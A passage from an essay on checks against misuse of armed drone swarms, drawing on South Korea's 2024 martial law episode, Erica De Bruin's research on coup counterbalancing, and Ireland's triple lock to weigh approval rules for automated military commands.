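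Officials later produced a false proclamation bearing the signatures of the prime minister and the defence minister to hide the missing countersignatures, and then destroyed it. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence against Yoon for this, for violating ministers' right to deliberate, and for using his guards to resist arrest. ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) reports that nine ministers were not invited to the meeting or heard about it too late.

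A drone that checked for countersignatures would have rejected Yoon's order that night, and a reliable time stamp would have exposed the false document. But Yoon might have obtained the signatures in advance if the drones had required them. The defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, was one of the plotters, and the prime minister signed the false proclamation afterwards. This is fairly strong evidence against relying only on signers from the executive.

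### What the soldiers did and what the Assembly did

The Assembly's power to end martial law was the formal check that worked. At about 1 a.m., 190 members voted to end it, more than the 151 needed, and none voted against. Fewer than 20 of the 190 came from Yoon's own party, so the opposition members present could have passed the motion alone. Under the same constitution, a president with a loyal majority in the Assembly would have faced a much weaker check.

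Yoon had tried to stop the vote. According to the Constitutional Court, he told the army's special warfare commander and others to break down the doors and drag out the people inside. Yoon denied ordering soldiers to remove lawmakers. He also called the national police chief six times, and the police blocked the entrances. Some lawmakers climbed over the wall, but others never got in.

Many soldiers obeyed their orders to go to the Assembly, and some broke windows to enter the building. But others slowed the operation. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, an operations officer at the command that defends Seoul, withheld clearance for the special forces' helicopters to enter restricted airspace because nobody had explained the purpose of the flight. This delayed them by about 40 minutes, until his superiors let them through. Another colonel, Cho Sung-hyun, later testified that he had received an order to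 bring out lawmakers and had told reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge.

The Constitutional Court attributed the speed of the vote to citizens' resistance and to the "passive performance of duties by the military and police". In *South Korea's Impeachment Tests*, Kwak (2025) also credits the protesters, the hesitant troops and the lawmakers who climbed the walls.

Reluctant soldiers and determined civilians gave the Assembly about two and a half hours, which members used to exercise their constitutional power to end martial law. They might never have held the vote without that delay, and if they had lacked the legal power, they could only have issued a protest that Yoon was free to ignore. The cabinet's formal role achieved very little that night, although it later helped to convict Yoon.

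The cabinet requirement even gave Yoon a reason to delay the end of martial law, because the constitution requires the cabinet to deliberate on ending it as well as on declaring it. Yoon announced at about 4:30 a.m. that he would lift it once enough ministers had arrived for a quorum. Troops had already begun to leave the Assembly, but an order to stop dangerous machines shouldn't have to wait for a quorum.

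Vacant seats also nearly weakened the next check, the Constitutional Court. After the Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, six justices had to agree to remove him. Only six of the nine seats were filled at the time, so one dissent could have kept him in office. Two more justices joined before the decision, and Hong notes in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* that all eight voted to remove him on 4 April 2025.

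In February 2026 a Seoul district court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection, and his appeal is under way. These judgments may deter the next president, but they came long after the soldiers had left the Assembly. They also depended on the plot failing, because if it had succeeded, its leaders might have arrested the judges before they could rule. The Constitutional Court found that officials had tried to locate former senior judges for possible arrest.

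South Korea is only one case, and luck played a part in it. The plotters had prepared badly, many lawmakers were close enough to reach the building, and people remembered earlier military rule. Some officers who described their restraint in court had good reason to present their conduct favourably. The evidence that hesitation mattered is strong, but nobody knows how often other armies would hesitate.

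### The same night with automated forces

If Yoon had commanded the swarm of 1,000 drones from the earlier example, it could have surrounded the Assembly in 20 minutes, without a colonel asking what the flight was for or a soldier hesitating to push back a lawmaker. The Assembly ended martial law with 190 votes when it needed 151, so keeping out another 40 members would have prevented it.

A rule requiring the legislature's approval before the drones move would be much harder to defeat by locking lawmakers out, because Yoon would still have lacked approval even if he had kept every member out of the building. Under the actual rule, martial law continued unless the Assembly met, so each lawmaker who couldn't get in made it more likely to continue. A legislature that keeps the power to stop an operation after it starts should therefore let members vote remotely with secure keys, though a plotter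 might then try to cut their connections.

Colonel Kim's delay suggests another safeguard. He was applying an ordinary rule about restricted airspace that wasn't meant to prevent coups. An automated force could easily lose such rules, because engineers tend to remove steps that slow a system down. A government could keep some of them by requiring commanders to state the purpose of any large movement of drones over the capital and get clearance from a separate office. This would work only if the commander's own superiors couldn't give the clearance instead, as they eventually did in Seoul.

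On 4 December 2026, the Seoul High Court sentenced former President Yoon to 23 years in prison, reduced from 30, for approving drone flights into North Korea in 2024. The court found that he wanted to provoke an attack that could justify martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). His lawyers had argued that the flights were a response to North Korean balloons carrying rubbish.

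This case shows a weakness in requiring strict approval only for domestic commands. A small operation abroad could create an emergency that a leader then uses to justify force at home. Anyone asked to approve the domestic use of armed drones should therefore receive a full list of recent operations that might have provoked the threat.

### Dividing the weapons between rival forces

The political scientist Erica De Bruin has studied counterbalancing, in which a ruler divides armed force by building armed organisations outside the regular army to protect against a coup. These include presidential guards, militarised police and militias. De Bruin presented the main results in *Preventing Coups d'État* (2018) and developed them in a book, *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020).

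De Bruin studied security forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010, identifying those that were independent of the regular military and could plausibly intervene in the capital. De Bruin used statistical models to test whether coups were less common, or less successful, in countries with more of these forces, adjusting for other differences between the countries. De Bruin also reconstructed individual coup attempts to see how the rival forces behaved.

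Coup attempts were more likely to fail against rulers who had counterbalanced the army with a separate armed force. According to De Bruin, this is because a coup depends on officers expecting it to succeed. Plotters in a single army can use its chain of command to make victory look inevitable. A separate force is harder to win over because it has its own commanders and communications. Its members may also resist because they expect to lose their jobs or their lives if the ruler falls.

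Counterbalancing didn't appear to reduce the number of coup attempts. Creating a new force raised the risk of an attempt in the following year, apparently because army officers resented losing money and influence and wanted to act before the rival grew stronger. In Ghana, for example, President Kwame Nkrumah built up a guard regiment outside the army's control. Resentment of the regiment helped motivate the officers who defeated it and overthrew him in 1966.

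De Bruin argues that having rival forces can also turn a quick seizure of power into prolonged fighting, once a second organisation has the means and the motive to resist. In Sudan, for example, the ruler Omar al-Bashir built up the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces partly as protection against the army. The two forces jointly removed him in 2019 and carried out another coup together in 2021. In 2023 they went to war with each other, and the fighting has since displaced more than ten million people.

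These statistics can't fully separate cause from effect. Rulers who fear a coup have more reason to counterbalance, which could hide some of counterbalancing's deterrent effect. The timing of attempts makes this less of a problem for the finding that a new force provokes them, but a ruler may create the force because a coup already seems close. Plots that officers abandon before acting are also hard to count, and the data end before any country had large numbers of military drones.

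A bigger difficulty is that counterbalancing protects rulers, whereas a cross-branch rule also has to protect the public from them. South Korea's police and army were separate, but both answered to Yoon, so both went to the Assembly. For rival drone forces to stop a president, at least one would have to answer to somebody else. American states offer a partial model, since governors normally command their state's National Guard troops, but the president can take control of those troops in some circumstances.

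Suppose the federal government controlled 500 armed drones and state governors controlled another 500. A president who bypassed the approval rule would still face the governors' drones, which federal engineers couldn't reprogram because they wouldn't be kept in federal hangars. That is an advantage over a single swarm with four sets of keys. But if the governors resisted, the two swarms might fight over a city. Coups sometimes end without much bloodshed because human soldiers are often reluctant to shoot at fellow soldiers, a restraint that drones would lack.

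De Bruin's result about new forces also suggests that a government would do better to settle who controls drones, and who must approve their orders, before it buys many of them. If commanders already control 1,000 drones, a plan to transfer half to a rival gives those commanders a reason to use the drones first. An approval rule that takes power from people who already have it may have the same effect.

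### Bypass, repeal and deadlock

Yoon was able to bypass the countersignature rule because soldiers could act on a spoken order. Ireland's government is changing the triple lock openly, through a bill that opponents have been able to criticise since March 2025. Since then, some of the government's own supporters have forced it to keep part of the rule. Bypass is therefore the more urgent danger for AI commands, because parliament and the public have time to resist a slow repeal but may not be able to resist a drone swarm in a single night.

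Even a slow repeal can eventually remove all the protection. The triple lock rests on ordinary legislation, so a Dáil majority can help abolish it without asking voters, even though the government's 2002 promise helped win a referendum. The Senate's 60-vote rule had a similar weakness. A constitutional requirement would last longer, but it would also be harder to correct if an institution whose approval was required stopped functioning. Ireland can't reform the Security Council, so changing its own law is the only remedy it controls.

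Ireland's four staff went home when the Security Council did nothing, but martial law in South Korea would have continued if the Assembly had done nothing. Armed drones over a city should follow the Irish pattern and stop if the signers do not act. They need a safe way to stop, though, because switching off a system that is protecting people could cause the harm the signers wanted to avoid.

Ireland's experience also suggests when to choose an independent signer over a dependable one. Outsiders are worth including when inaction does little harm, as when Ireland left four headquarters jobs in Rome. But a foreign government that disagrees with Dublin or Seoul shouldn't be able to stop drones that are defending a parliament under attack.
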